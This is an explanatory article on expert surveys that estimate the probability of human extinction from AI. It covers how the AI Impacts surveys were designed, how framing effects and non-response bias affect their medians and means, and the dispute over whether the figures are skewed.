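# Expert Surveys of the Probability of Human Extinction from AI, and the Charge That the Figures Support the Authority of AI Developers

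## What it means to ask for a probability of extinction

Surveys of the probability of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) ask people to estimate, from 0 to 100%, how likely it is that AI will kill all humans or do some comparable and permanent harm. Since 2016, researchers have surveyed thousands of people, including people who have published AI papers, specialists in AI safety, and forecasters with good records on other subjects. The median answers range from well under 1% to 25%, depending on whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question. In the press and online, such an estimate is usually called p(doom).

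### Degrees of belief

An estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI is a subjective probability. It states how strongly a person believes that extinction will happen, whereas a frequency is counted from records. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of p(doom), gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who went through parish death records in 1662 and found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his figure, but there are no such records for extinction caused by AI because it has never happened.

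Subjective probabilities still have to follow some rules. Someone who gives 10% to extinction by 2100 must give 90% to survival until then, and cannot consistently give 15% to extinction by 2050. But the rules only exclude contradictions, so a person who answers 1% and a person who answers 90% may both be consistent.

Most forecasts can also be checked against a record of outcomes. If a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A single day can't establish this, because a 70% forecast is compatible with both rain and sunshine.

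A single forecast of extinction is hard to test. If extinction happens, nobody remains to score the forecast, and if it does not, survival provides little evidence of the forecast's accuracy. Suppose one person gives a 5% probability of extinction by 2100, another gives 20%, and humanity is alive in 2101. The first had assigned 95% to survival and the second 80%, so the outcome favours the first by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which is close to no evidence. If the two had made a hundred such forecasts about unconnected events, none of which then occurred, the factor would be 0.95/0.80 raised to the hundredth power, or roughly 29 million.

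Forecasters have no track record on human extinction, and a good record on other questions may not make up for that. Superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, may find that about 17% of the events they rate at 17% do happen. Cosmos Institute argues that they achieved this calibration on questions with short horizons, similar past events and regular feedback, and that it "tells us nothing" about their estimate for an unprecedented event. That is perhaps too strong, because careful habits may carry over, but a record on elections and ceasefires does not show that they do.

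Forecasters usually start with a reference class, a set of similar past cases that supplies a base rate. AI-caused extinction might belong with new technologies that went wrong, catastrophes that befell whole species, or changes in the nature of intelligence, and each choice suggests a different number. Some critics would drop the numbers from policy altogether for reasons like these.

### What counts as doom

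The term p(doom) began as an in-joke in the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with reasoning and, from early on, the dangers of AI. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use it, in a 2009 comment on the community's forum, LessWrong. It spread to the general press in 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and an open letter from researchers about the dangers of AI. Cosmos Institute gives figures of 10 to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, 0% for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and 95 to 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is not clear that the three were answering the same question.

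Extinction is the death of all humans. Disempowerment is a severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, which people may survive. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers both. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also count a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove as existential, and reserve "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery. By that standard the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, was catastrophic but not existential. Because existential catastrophe includes extinction, a person's probability for existential catastrophe cannot be lower than their probability for extinction, and it may be many times higher.

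A comment under Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) gives an example of two people using the term for different outcomes. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning human disempowerment. Bob gives 5%, meaning that AI kills everyone. Bob also thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, but he accepts it for the sake of progress. They nearly agree about what will happen and disagree about whether it is tolerable, but Alice concludes that they disagree about the forecast.

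In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, estimated about a 50% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. A newspaper headline reported a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom".

Deadlines and conditions also change the question. King lists some of the things people mean by the term: that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as humans across the board), or soon after somebody builds superintelligence, which would far surpass humans. King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any time in the indefinite future.

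A small annual risk of extinction adds up to a large one over a long enough period. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction per year from all causes. The chance over n years is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which comes to about 1% for ten years, 9.5% for a century and 63% for a thousand years. Someone who accepted the annual figure could give any of these three answers, depending on the period they were asked about.

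A condition such as "if advanced AI is built" removes one source of doubt from the answer. Leaving aside extinction by more primitive systems, the relation is

P(AI causes extinction by 2100) = P(advanced AI by 2100) × P(extinction by 2100, given advanced AI by 2100).

Someone who thinks advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 20% chance of killing everyone by then if it does arrive, should answer 20% to the conditional question and 10% to the unconditional one. Two people who disagree can also give the same unconditional answer. One may be certain that advanced AI is coming and think it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, while the other gives it only a 20% chance of coming and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. Both would answer 10%. News of rapid technical progress would push the second person's answer towards 50% and leave the first person's unchanged.

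### From many answers to one figure

A survey produces a list of numbers, but its readers usually see only one. Suppose ten people answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 90%.

The median, the midpoint of the answers when sorted, is 5%. The mean, their sum divided by ten, is 15.3%. Four of the ten respondents put the risk at 10% or more. A journalist could give quite different impressions of the same answers by truthfully reporting that the typical respondent sees a 1-in-20 chance, that the average estimate is above 15%, or that 40% of respondents see at least a 1-in-10 chance.

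The mean is high here because one respondent answered 90%. If that person had answered 20%, the mean would fall to 8.3% and the median would not change. The median therefore better describes the middle of the group, but it could be 5% even if a minority thought catastrophe almost certain. The share of respondents above a threshold shows such a minority, but it is sensitive to the exact threshold because people favour round numbers. In this list, 40% of respondents answered 10% or higher, but only 20% answered higher than 10%.

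Blank answers can also change the summary figures without any change in opinion. If the two people who answered 0% had instead skipped the question because they thought it silly, the median of the remaining eight answers would be 7.5%, the mean would be 19.1%, and half would be at 10% or more.

### The first surveys

Researchers were polled on the subject before polls asked for numerical probabilities. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) recounts a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming".

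*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal questionnaire that asked participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008 for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For superintelligent AI, the median was 10% for at least a million deaths, 5% for at least a billion, and 5% for human extinction. An engineered pandemic had higher medians for a million deaths (30%) and a billion (10%), but a lower one for extinction (2%). The respondents apparently thought that if AI killed on a very large scale, it would probably kill everyone. Their median for extinction from all causes together was 19%.

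These figures are weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people responded, and the respondents were all interested enough in global catastrophes to attend a conference about them. They also left out blank answers, and warn that some respondents may have left a blank to mean a probability of zero. Leaving out those zeros can only have raised the medians or left them unchanged, as the ten invented answers show.

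Müller and Bostrom ran a more formal survey by email in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The later AI Impacts surveys used a more demanding definition and worded their questions differently. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The question specified no time frame.

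| Group | Invited | Answered | Mean probability of "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 18% |

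The overall figure of 18% depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 answers, 115 came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The mean would be 14% if each of the four groups counted equally. The most cited researchers, whom a reader might take "experts" to mean, gave a mean of 8%, but only 29 of them replied. Müller and Bostrom report only means for this question, though they report medians for the others, so the 18% may well be far higher than a typical respondent's answer.

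Fewer than a third of those invited took part, so the results may suffer from non-response bias, since people who answer may hold different views from people who do not. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused with the words "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, and three then answered. Their answers did not support the suspicion that non-respondents expect HLMI later than respondents do, but three is a very small sample, and the published comparison covers only the dates, not the probability of catastrophe.

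The 5% figure from 2008 and the 18% figure from 2012 measure different things, so they don't show that estimates rose. The 2008 figure is the median probability of extinction before 2100, with no assumption that anyone builds superintelligent AI. The 2012 figure is the mean probability of existential catastrophe at any time, assuming that HLMI exists.

Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015), an article on a security company's news site, treats the mean probability of 18% as a share of experts. It also gives the number of experts surveyed as 550, which is roughly the number invited. The headline would be about right if 18 in 100 experts were certain of a catastrophe and the rest ruled it out, but the mean would also be 18% if every expert answered 18% and none expected a catastrophe.

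Better-informed writers make the same mistake. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read in the field, says that 5% of the experts in the 2016 survey of AI researchers predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. AI Impacts, the research group that helped run the survey, describes the 5% as the probability that the researchers gave to an outcome near human extinction in severity.

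Critics argue that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because they are not based on a record of past outcomes and the answers change depending on how the question is asked. A separate charge is that the figures, accurate or not, serve to justify the authority of the companies building AI.

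## The AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2024

The 5% that Astral Codex Ten misread comes from the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the most cited series of surveys on the subject. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, she and her colleagues emailed people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues and asked them when AI would reach various abilities and how good or bad the consequences might be. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology, Grace says the paper on the first round was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017.

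AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that almost all of its questions repeated those of the 2016 survey. The 2023 survey changed little. A different team ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so its results are hard to compare with those of the other surveys.

### Invitations and payment

For the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of about 21,800 researchers who had published in 2022 at the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them.

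To test whether payment would raise the response rate in the 2023 survey, the researchers first wrote to two pilot groups, each 5% of the list, and offered one group $50 or an equal donation to charity. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everybody, including the unpaid pilot group. They kept the invitations vague about the subject so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to take part. After several reminders, they closed the survey on 24 October 2023 with 2,778 responses. That was 15% of the people they had contacted, excluding the 1,607 emails that bounced or failed.

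| Round | Venues | Invitations | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 20,066 (18,459 delivered) | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | the same six | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |

The response rate has fallen with every round. The 10% for 2024 is a share of all the addresses on the list. On that basis the 2023 rate would be about 14%, so the latest fall is slightly smaller than the difference between the reported rates.

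Grace and colleagues looked for signs of non-response bias in the 2023 survey and found nothing that would change the results much, though critics dispute how far the sample can be trusted. They also compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the whole sample, to see whether the four new venues had brought in people with different opinions. Where they checked, the answers were similar, so the new venues probably do not explain the differences from 2022.

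### Random assignment and the combining of answers

To keep the survey short, the researchers give each respondent a random selection of the questions, and usually only one wording of any question that has several. Two groups of several hundred people, drawn at random from the same pool, should hold nearly the same opinions on average. If groups given different wordings differ in their answers by more than chance would explain, the wording is the likely cause.

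The questions about dates come in two forms. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities, and say in how many years they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. The other half get fixed years, and state the probability that the milestone will have been reached within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to the three points, the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, which gives that person's probability Fᵢ(t) that the milestone arrives within t years. They then average the curves of all n respondents:

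F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The survey papers report the date at which F(t) reaches 50%. A 50% date of 2047 for a milestone means that the respondents' probabilities for its arrival by 2047 average 50%. The middle respondent might name a different date.

Respondents answer the extinction questions with a percentage. The researchers clean up the entries, for instance by changing "<20" to 20, and drop answers that make no sense as numbers. They then report the median and the mean without fitting a curve.

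### The four questions about very bad outcomes

The oldest of the relevant questions, called the long-run question here, follows Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The surveys define HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

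*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, lists the median answers as 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to 80%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%. Each figure is the median for one outcome alone, so the five together are not a typical respondent's forecast.

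In the 2022 and 2023 rounds the researchers also asked about extinction directly, in up to three versions, of which each respondent saw one:

- The plain extinction question asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
- The loss-of-control question asks for the probability of the same outcome, with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as its cause.
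- The 100-year question, new in 2023, repeats the plain extinction question and adds "within the next 100 years".

All three combine extinction with disempowerment, so none of the answers is a probability that everyone will die.

| Question | Round | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run question, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| Long-run question, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
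| Plain extinction question | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Plain extinction question | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Plain extinction question | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% |
| Loss-of-control question | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Loss-of-control question | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year question | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The press accounts of the 2024 round give the number of answers only for the three extinction questions together, which was 1,489.

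Answers to the direct questions hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. But on the long-run question, the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

Most respondents are not confident that AI will lead to either disaster or paradise. In 2023, 68.3% of respondents to the long-run question thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 58.6% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. A respondent may therefore assign high probabilities to both extinction and a wonderful future, which makes "optimist" and "pessimist" poor labels for such people.

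### Where the answers conflict

A catastrophe within 100 years is also a catastrophe at some time, so its probability cannot exceed the probability over all time. The 2023 means are consistent with this, at 14.4% for the 100-year question and 16.2% for the question with no time limit. Taken at face value, they imply that almost nine-tenths of the risk falls in the next century. But many respondents may have pictured the same event in both cases and paid little attention to the deadline. Both medians are 5%, which fits either interpretation.

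Human inability to control AI is only one way in which advances in AI could cause extinction. Another is a war that people fight with AI weapons that obey them perfectly. Answers to the loss-of-control question should therefore be lower than answers to the broader question, but they were higher. In 2023 the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the broader question, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%. The standard deviations that Grace and colleagues published imply that the difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance, because only about 150 people answered each question.

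A few added words doubled the median, even though they described a narrower event. The two groups were similar, so their medians cannot both be right, although no individual contradicted themselves because nobody saw both questions. People often judge an outcome to be more likely when they are also given a cause, perhaps because they can picture it more easily. Some respondents may also have read the narrower question as conditional, and estimated how likely extinction would be if humans had already lost control.

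The comparison with the long-run question is less exact, but the difference in means is larger. The long-run question assumes that HLMI exists, which should raise the answers, whereas the plain extinction question allows that nobody ever builds it. "Extremely bad" is also at least as broad as extinction, on most readings. Yet the 2023 mean is 9% for the long-run question and 16.2% for the plain one. The long-run question's format may lower the answers, because respondents have to divide 100% among "extremely bad" and four other outcomes. Some respondents, like Bob in the earlier example, may also not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. Grace and colleagues call the answers to the extinction questions mostly consistent and close to those on the long-run question. This is fair for the medians, which are all 5% or 10%, but less so for the means, which range from 9% to 19.4% in a single round.

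### The 2024 round

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. On its website, the organisation calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 round.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the fullest press account of the results. The researchers invited people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. They received 2,052 responses, removed people they had invited by mistake, and analysed 1,580. On the plain extinction question, the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three extinction questions, the mean was 18.2%, 51% of respondents answered 10% or higher, and 26% answered 25% or higher. SMARTmania's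 *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, reports the same median and rounds the mean to 18%.

The median doubled, but the other figures changed much less. The mean on the plain extinction question rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Pooling the three questions for 2023, weighted by the number of answers, gives a mean of 16.6%, against 18.2% in 2024. If the answers in 2024 were about as spread out as before, that difference is roughly twice its standard error, so there was probably a small but real rise among the people who replied.

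The median jumped because so many people answer either 5% or 10%. Suppose 50 people answer 5% and 49 answer 10%. The median is 5%. If one person moves from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, while the mean rises by about 0.05 percentage points. Something like this seems to have happened between the two rounds. In 2023, the share of respondents who answered 10% or higher was 51.4% on the loss-of-control question, and at least 41.2% but no more than half on the other two. That puts the share across all three questions between about 44% and 48%. In 2024 it was 51%. This shift of three to seven points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

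It is also unclear how much of the shift came from people changing their minds. The two rounds sampled authors from different years, and a smaller share replied in 2024. Portfolio reports the researchers' warning that the sample probably has too few people from frontier developers, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. If their staff rate the risk unusually high or low, a falling share of them in the sample would move the figures even if nobody's opinion changed.

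The 2016 figure of 5% is a poor starting point for a trend because it comes from a different question than the 2024 figure of 10%. The 2016 figure comes from the long-run question, and the 2024 figure comes from the plain extinction question, which AI Impacts tabulates only from 2022. The medians on the plain question are 5%, 5% and 10%.

Respondents drew different conclusions about policy from their estimates. When asked in 2024 what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the present one, 29% the present pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed more about research, with 72% in favour of giving AI safety research more priority.

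Respondents worried more about false information than about extinction. When the researchers asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 83% of respondents considered the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. A scenario can rank high on this scale either because it is terrible or because it is nearly certain, so a person can consistently worry more about deepfakes than about a 10% chance of extinction.

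The answers were 21 months old at publication. Portfolio presented them alongside the public warnings that current and former employees of AI companies made that month.

### The spread behind the median

In 2023, answers to the plain extinction question had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below 0%, a spread that large means a long tail of high answers. The median was 5%, and the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers, was 19 points. Quartiles of 1% and 20% would fit these figures. The interquartile range was 29 points for the loss-of-control question, which fits quartiles of 1% and 30%, and 19.9 points for the 100-year question, which fits quartiles of 0.1% and 20%.

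Every median for a very bad outcome in the table is exactly 5% or 10%, which suggests that people strongly favour round numbers. If several hundred respondents had spread their answers evenly over the low percentages, the medians would have been values such as 4% or 7%, and would have changed a little with each survey. Respondents were probably choosing among a few familiar sizes of risk (1 in 100, 1 in 20, 1 in 10), so the gap between 5% and 10% may reflect no more than a choice between neighbouring options.

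In one passage, Grace and colleagues say that 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents gave "greater than" a 10% chance, but the figure they refer to counts answers of 10% or higher. Because so many respondents answered exactly 10%, the share above 10% must be considerably lower.

In 2024 the mean came mostly from the quarter of respondents who gave the highest answers. About 49% answered below 10%, 25% answered between 10% and 25%, and 26% answered 25% or higher. If the low group averaged 3% and the middle group 15%, which are guesses, the high group must have averaged about 50% to produce the overall mean of 18.2%. It would then account for about 13 of those 18 points. The mean therefore largely reflects how high that group's answers were, and indicates little about the half of the sample who answered below 10%.

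### Tasks and occupations

In this series, question wording has its largest effect on the dates respondents predict. Besides HLMI, the researchers ask some respondents about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The HLMI question sets the same conditions but refers to tasks instead of occupations.

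An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore come before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or soon after it, but respondents place it decades later.

| Round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
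|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016 the gap was also more than sixty years. (AI Impacts first gave the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, which some accounts still use, and moved it by a year after changes to its code and data cleaning.)

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they note that the two sets of questions differ in more than the definition. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so people who expect a war or a collapse may give a later date for FAOL. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. These concrete cases may make full automation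 seem more remote. People may also think of manual work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or, despite the instructions, estimate when employers would actually replace their staff.

The disruption clause seems unlikely to explain the whole 56-year gap, because the two groups would then have to hold the same view of technology and differ only in the assumptions they answered under. The other explanations are all framing effects, in which people picture different things when they read nearly equivalent definitions.

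*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also treats the gap as a framing effect, but it mistakenly quotes Müller and Bostrom's weaker definition of HLMI. Under that definition the gap would not be puzzling, since a machine could match typical workers in most professions long before it surpassed all workers in every profession.

The difference between fixed years and fixed probabilities is cleaner evidence that the form of the question affects the answer, because both groups read the same definition of HLMI. In 2023, the 50% date was 34 years away for respondents given fixed years and 17 years away for those given fixed probabilities. Earlier rounds showed the same tendency. The researchers don't know which form is more accurate, so they combine the two with equal weight, and the published date depends on that choice.

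These effects are large compared with the changes that make headlines. From 2016 to 2024, a period of rapid progress in AI, the 50% date for HLMI moved 19 years closer, from 2061 to 2042. In 2024 alone, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 56 years. The dates themselves therefore deserve little trust, but the trend towards earlier dates is still informative, because each round repeats the questions and any bias from the wording should be similar each time.

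The finding that respondents do not seem to hold settled estimates that survive a change of wording also applies to the extinction questions, which were put to the same kind of people. The 56 years should not be used as a margin of error for those questions, because a date can shift by a century while a probability must stay between 0 and 100%. The extinction questions differ from one another by only a phrase, which makes them a mild test of how much wording matters, yet their medians vary by a factor of two. Other researchers have since put altered versions of the question to other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, surveyed the audience of a public event at Harvard.

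In answer to the 100-year question, respondents in 2023 put most of the extinction risk before 2123. That fits better with machines being able to do everything by about 2047 than with full automation having only an even chance of arriving by 2116, since much of the danger would then fall after 2123. Respondents may therefore have had the earlier date in mind when they estimated the risk of extinction, although nobody can tell from averages whether the same individuals hold both views.

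### What Grace and colleagues claim

Grace and colleagues, who run the series, write that the predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". They note that their respondents are experts in AI but have, as far as anyone knows, no unusual skill at forecasting, and that subject experts in other fields have often forecast badly. They also treat the framing effects as evidence against the figures, because an answer that changes with unimportant details of the question is probably inaccurate. The wide disagreement among respondents is another reason for doubt, since only a few of them can be close to the truth.

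But they also observe that the average of many noisy guesses is sometimes fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. Averaging works when the errors cancel, but it does not remove errors that most respondents share, and the loss-of-control question suggests that such errors exist. Their main argument for asking AI researchers is that somebody has to make educated guesses about the future of AI, and people who know the technology and have watched it develop are among the best placed to do so. They want readers to use the results alongside trends in hardware, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters.

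Grace defends the survey's method more forcefully than its numbers. In the methodology FAQ, AI Impacts complains that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust and credible the survey is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one of several criticisms, objects to the survey's wording and its links to the effective altruism movement.

Grace and colleagues argue that the wide range of answers shows there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that a catastrophe of this kind is either certain or implausible. The data support that much, since a majority of respondents in 2023 gave at least 5% to an outcome on the scale of extinction, whichever of the four questions they answered. Oddly, though, when respondents in the same round were asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research,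 44% said "to a large extent" and another 10.7% said "almost entirely".

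## The dispute over whether the AI Impacts figures are skewed

When the 2023 survey results came out in January 2024, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American then spoke to researchers who thought the survey leaned towards alarm. One had read the questions and declined to take part, another had ignored the invitation, and a third had answered and later regretted it. They objected to the questions, the choice of respondents and the organisers' backers, while other critics were more troubled by the low response rate. Katja Grace answered most of these objections in her October 2025 methodology FAQ for AI Impacts.

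### Low response

About one in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and 51% of those who answered the extinction questions gave a probability of 10% or higher. Suppose 1,000 researchers had been invited and 100 had replied, 51 of them with 10% or higher. The views of the other 900 are unknown, so the share of all 1,000 who would answer 10% or higher could be anywhere from 5.1%, if none of the 900 would, to 95.1%, if all of them would.

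In general, if a fraction r of the people invited reply, and a fraction s of those hold some opinion, the share among everyone invited lies between

rs and rs + (1 − r).

The gap between the two limits is 1 − r, where r is the response rate, so a survey with ten times as many respondents and the same response rate would have limits just as far apart. For 2023, when 15% replied and roughly 46% of them answered 10% or higher, the limits are about 7% and 92%.

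The extremes are very unlikely, because they require opinion to decide almost completely who replies. A more useful calculation asks how strong the link between opinion and replying would have to be. If people who would answer 10% or higher are k times as likely to reply as everyone else, the share among all those invited is

p = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

| How likely worried researchers are to reply, compared with others | Share of all invited who would answer 10% or higher, if 51% of respondents do |
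|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |
| Nine times as likely | 10% |

AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers argued over which row of such a table is realistic. One commenter thought a 15% response rate was too low to support any conclusion about AI researchers in general, and noted that leading medical journals ask for more than 60%. Another replied that a threefold difference was implausible because the invitation described the subject only as progress in AI. The largest differences the organisers had measured, such as those between academia and industry, were about 1.5-fold. With a difference of that size, a reported share of 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

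This is a good defence of the claim that a large minority of researchers see a substantial risk, which would hold even with a threefold difference in response rates. The median of 5% is more sensitive to such differences. On the long-run question in 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as others, they would make up only half of those invited, and any larger difference would put the true median below 5%. The organisers measured larger differences than this between some groups of researchers.

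In the FAQ, Grace defends the response rate as normal. She cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. But answers can be biased even when the response rate is normal, so her defense is not a reason to believe one row of the table over another.

### What the participation checks add

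To see how people who answered the 2023 survey differed from those who did not, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had guessed in Scientific American that busy senior researchers would ignore the survey and junior ones would answer it. She was right about who replied, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average.

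Seniority made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59.0% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, about the same share as in the whole sample, although the share fell to 48.0% among those who had spent twenty years or more in their field. Academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Respondents who had studied in Asia had a median of 10%, and people who had studied there were less likely to reply, so correcting for their lower response rate would, if anything, raise the overall figure.

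Comparing the public profiles of respondents and non-respondents can help correct for the mix of groups in the sample, but not for selection within a group. If too few industry researchers reply, a statistician can give more weight to those who did, but this works only if their views are similar to those of the industry researchers who did not reply. If worried researchers in both industry and academia are twice as likely to reply as their unworried colleagues, the weighting does not remove the bias. Public profiles do not record views on extinction, so comparing them cannot show whether this has happened.

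The organisers keep the invitation vague to prevent this kind of selection, though recipients could still recognise them or follow links to the earlier surveys. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations with no logo and others with various logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Before reminders, 8 to 9% of people replied whichever logo they saw. She admits this was not a careful experiment, and similar response rates don't prove that the same kinds of people replied, because a logo may attract some people and put off about as many others.

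In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could see the first three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. In the worst case, where all of them would have answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or higher would fall only from about 46% to about 39%.

In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and Grace calculates that the medians on the extinction questions would still be at least 5% if everyone who left or skipped them had been among the least worried. This defence is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished. Grace also argues that if people don't leave when they see the extinction questions, few can have declined to take part because they expected them. That is less convincing, because someone ten minutes into a survey that pays $50 may well finish it whatever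 they think of the questions, whereas deleting an emailed invitation takes no effort.

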